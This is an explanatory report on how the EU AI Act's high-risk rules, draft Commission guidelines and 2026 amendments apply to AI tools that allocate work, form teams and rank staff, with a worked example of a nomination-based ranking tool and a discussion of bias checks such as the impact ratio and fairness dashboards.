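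The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that task allocation is on the high-risk list because complex or visible assignments can lead to promotion, while repetitive work can rule it out. This fits research on leader emergence, in which people who get responsibility early have more chances to show they can lead.

The European Commission distinguishes facts about the worker, such as performance ratings, punctuality and response times, from external facts that would prevent someone from doing the task, such as unavailability, location or lack of a required licence. A tool that uses only external facts is outside the category, provided those facts do not stand in for nationality or ethnicity.

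Skills are harder to classify. Anyone can check whether someone has a forklift permit, but a colleague's rating of someone's design skills is closer to a performance rating. A talent marketplace that uses both kinds of information would probably be high-risk because of the colleague ratings.

The closest example to team formation is a law firm's system for allocating clients' cases, which the European Commission describes on its AI Act help site. The system bases its allocation on a single score that combines lawyers' billing hours, turnaround times, responsiveness to email and participation in voluntary activities. The Commission classes it as high-risk because it affects the lawyers' present work and long-term careers.

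Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a note for the law firm DLA Piper, advises employers that a tool may be high-risk if it heavily influences how they evaluate workers, even when a person makes the final decision. The experiments on ranked lists support this approach, since people often choose from near the top.

The EU AI Act can classify a tool as high-risk because it monitors workers, even if it doesn't affect their pay. The European Commission includes "patterns of interaction with colleagues" in the behaviour that a tool might monitor, so an influence score attached to a name, or a report on how long each person spoke, would probably count as high-risk if an employer used it to monitor or evaluate staff. Since February 2025, the Act has banned workplace use of meeting software that infers workers' emotions from their voices or faces, except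 for medical or safety reasons.

### Suggestions and searches

Some tools that help with staffing are outside the rules or exempt from them. The table shows how the Commission classifies several examples.

| What the tool does | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks candidates for recruiters, who can override it | High-risk | The ranking is a main input to the decision |
| Assigns work by availability or required licence | Outside the category | It uses only external facts |
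| Organises CVs into a database that recruiters search | Exempt | It does not evaluate anyone |
| Helps job seekers find vacancies, showing the results only to them | Outside the category | The employer does not control it |
| Tells couriers which areas will be busy | Outside the category | Couriers can ignore it without penalty |

The courier example may not cover a program that only suggests teammates. Users can ignore the suggestions in both cases, but the couriers are also the people the tool affects. When a manager searches for teammates, Ana cannot do anything about being left off the list.

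The employer controls an internal marketplace that suggests projects to employees, so it also differs from the job seeker's assistant. The European Commission classes an employment agency's system as high-risk if it suggests vacancies to job seekers or ranks job seekers for vacancies, partly because the system affects which opportunities they see. The same reasoning could apply to a marketplace that shows its best projects only to some employees.

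These classifications come from a draft, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released on 19 May 2026. Angene reported in June that the final version was due by the end of the year. New York City and several US states have their own rules on automated employment decisions. Whether those rules cover team assignment, as well as hiring and promotion, depends on how each one defines the decisions it regulates.

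### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk employment tools were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of these standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

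Many tools will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a vendor first sells a tool before 2 December 2027, the rules apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. The European Union extends this exemption to later copies of the same model, so a company could buy an older model in 2029 without either the company or the vendor taking on the new duties. Public authorities have a fixed deadline of 2 August 2030.

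This exemption suits software that stays the same, but a program retrained each year on new ratings could start to recommend quite different people while keeping its design. If regulators do not count retraining as a significant change, a tool could become more biased without coming under the rules.

### A tool that ranks people by past nominations

Suppose a company in the EU buys a new program in 2028 to rank its staff for projects. After each project, team members name the colleague who led it, and the program learns from these nominations. The nominations are judgements of how individuals behaved, so the program resembles the law firm's system and would very probably be high-risk.

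The vendor would have to examine the training data for bias, take steps to detect, prevent and correct it, document the system, and design it so that people can oversee it. The company would have to assign competent staff to that oversight and tell workers and their representatives that it was using the tool. If the company supplied the data, it would have to make sure they were relevant and sufficiently representative. That duty matters most here because the company's own staff made the nominations.

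None of this requires an independent audit, and the vendor of a staffing tool assesses its own product. The Act requires outside bodies to assess some high-risk systems, but the European Union notes that among Annex III systems this currently applies only to biometric ones, such as face recognition.

The Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. A spreadsheet that sorts staff by their number of nominations might therefore avoid all of the Act's duties, although it could produce almost the same ranking as an AI tool. EU equality law would apply to the company's decisions in either case.

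The company might instead paste the nominations into a general chatbot. If it turned the chatbot into a staffing system, the Act could treat the company itself as the provider, with a vendor's duties. The company might then need technical information that only the chatbot's developer has. Under the 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), developers do not have to hand over the documentation if they have clearly specified that customers must not turn their system into a high-risk one.

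### Whether a bias check would find the problem

Changing the names on the profiles is a good test of a language model, but a tool that uses only nominations would always pass it. Ana received no nominations in the invented quiz team, so such a tool would put her at the bottom of the list under any name.

Another common check is the impact ratio. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe it as the rate at which a tool suggests members of a group divided by the rate for the most favoured group. Auditors typically flag a value below 0.8 as discrimination.

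The retail chain's ratings would pass. In the earlier example, a shortlist of everyone with medium or high potential included 350 of 1,000 women and 410 of 1,000 men:

impact ratio = 0.35 ÷ 0.41 = 0.85

Yet a shortlist of top performers would have included women at 1.13 times the rate of men. Like demographic parity, the ratio does not account for past performance.

A check can also stop too early in the process. Suppose the program selects 40 of 100 men and 34 of 100 women for projects, and 8 of the men and 3 of the women become project leaders. The impact ratio is 0.85 for selection and 0.38 for leading a project. An audit of selection alone would miss the second gap, as in the tests of language models. But if men and women were equally likely to lead, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would happen about a fifth of the time. The company would need records from several years or departments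 to tell bias from chance.

The most useful check would compare men and women who had contributed equally, as measured by evidence other than nominations. That evidence could be project results, or ratings of the work by people who did not know the author's name. The check should also account for each team's gender mix, which affects how many votes women receive. Many companies lack such evidence, and those that have it may find it a better basis for ranking people than nominations.

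Checking for racial bias is also difficult because EU data protection law gives special protection to data on ethnic origin, though not to data on gender or age. Under the 2026 amendments, vendors and employers may use specially protected data to find and correct bias if anonymised or synthetic data will not do, but they must then delete it. The text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces mentions cases "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", which is what happens when one team's nominations help to choose the next team. The text permits employers to run such checks but does not require them to.

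### The people who oversee the tool

Someone at the company also has to understand the results. Verheyden and colleagues built a dashboard that shows how fairly a program suggests job vacancies to different groups, and tested it with 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers. They used synthetic data with known biases built in. Most participants correctly identified the most disadvantaged group, and those who spent longer on the task did better.

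Their grasp of the measures was much weaker. Their median score on a test of understanding was 39.6% before they used the dashboard and 43.2% afterwards. People who felt they understood the measures tended to know the terms already, whether or not they scored well. The human-resources employees did about as well as the job seekers.

The dashboard also combined four measures into one overall fairness score, using weights that each user chose. Choosing the weights lets people apply their own idea of fairness, but a manager who wanted a tool to pass could give less weight to whichever measure looked worst. Verheyden and colleagues recommend checking that people understand such a dashboard before they use it for higher-stakes decisions. An employer could also fix the weights, and decide which stages of team formation to check, before anyone sees the results.
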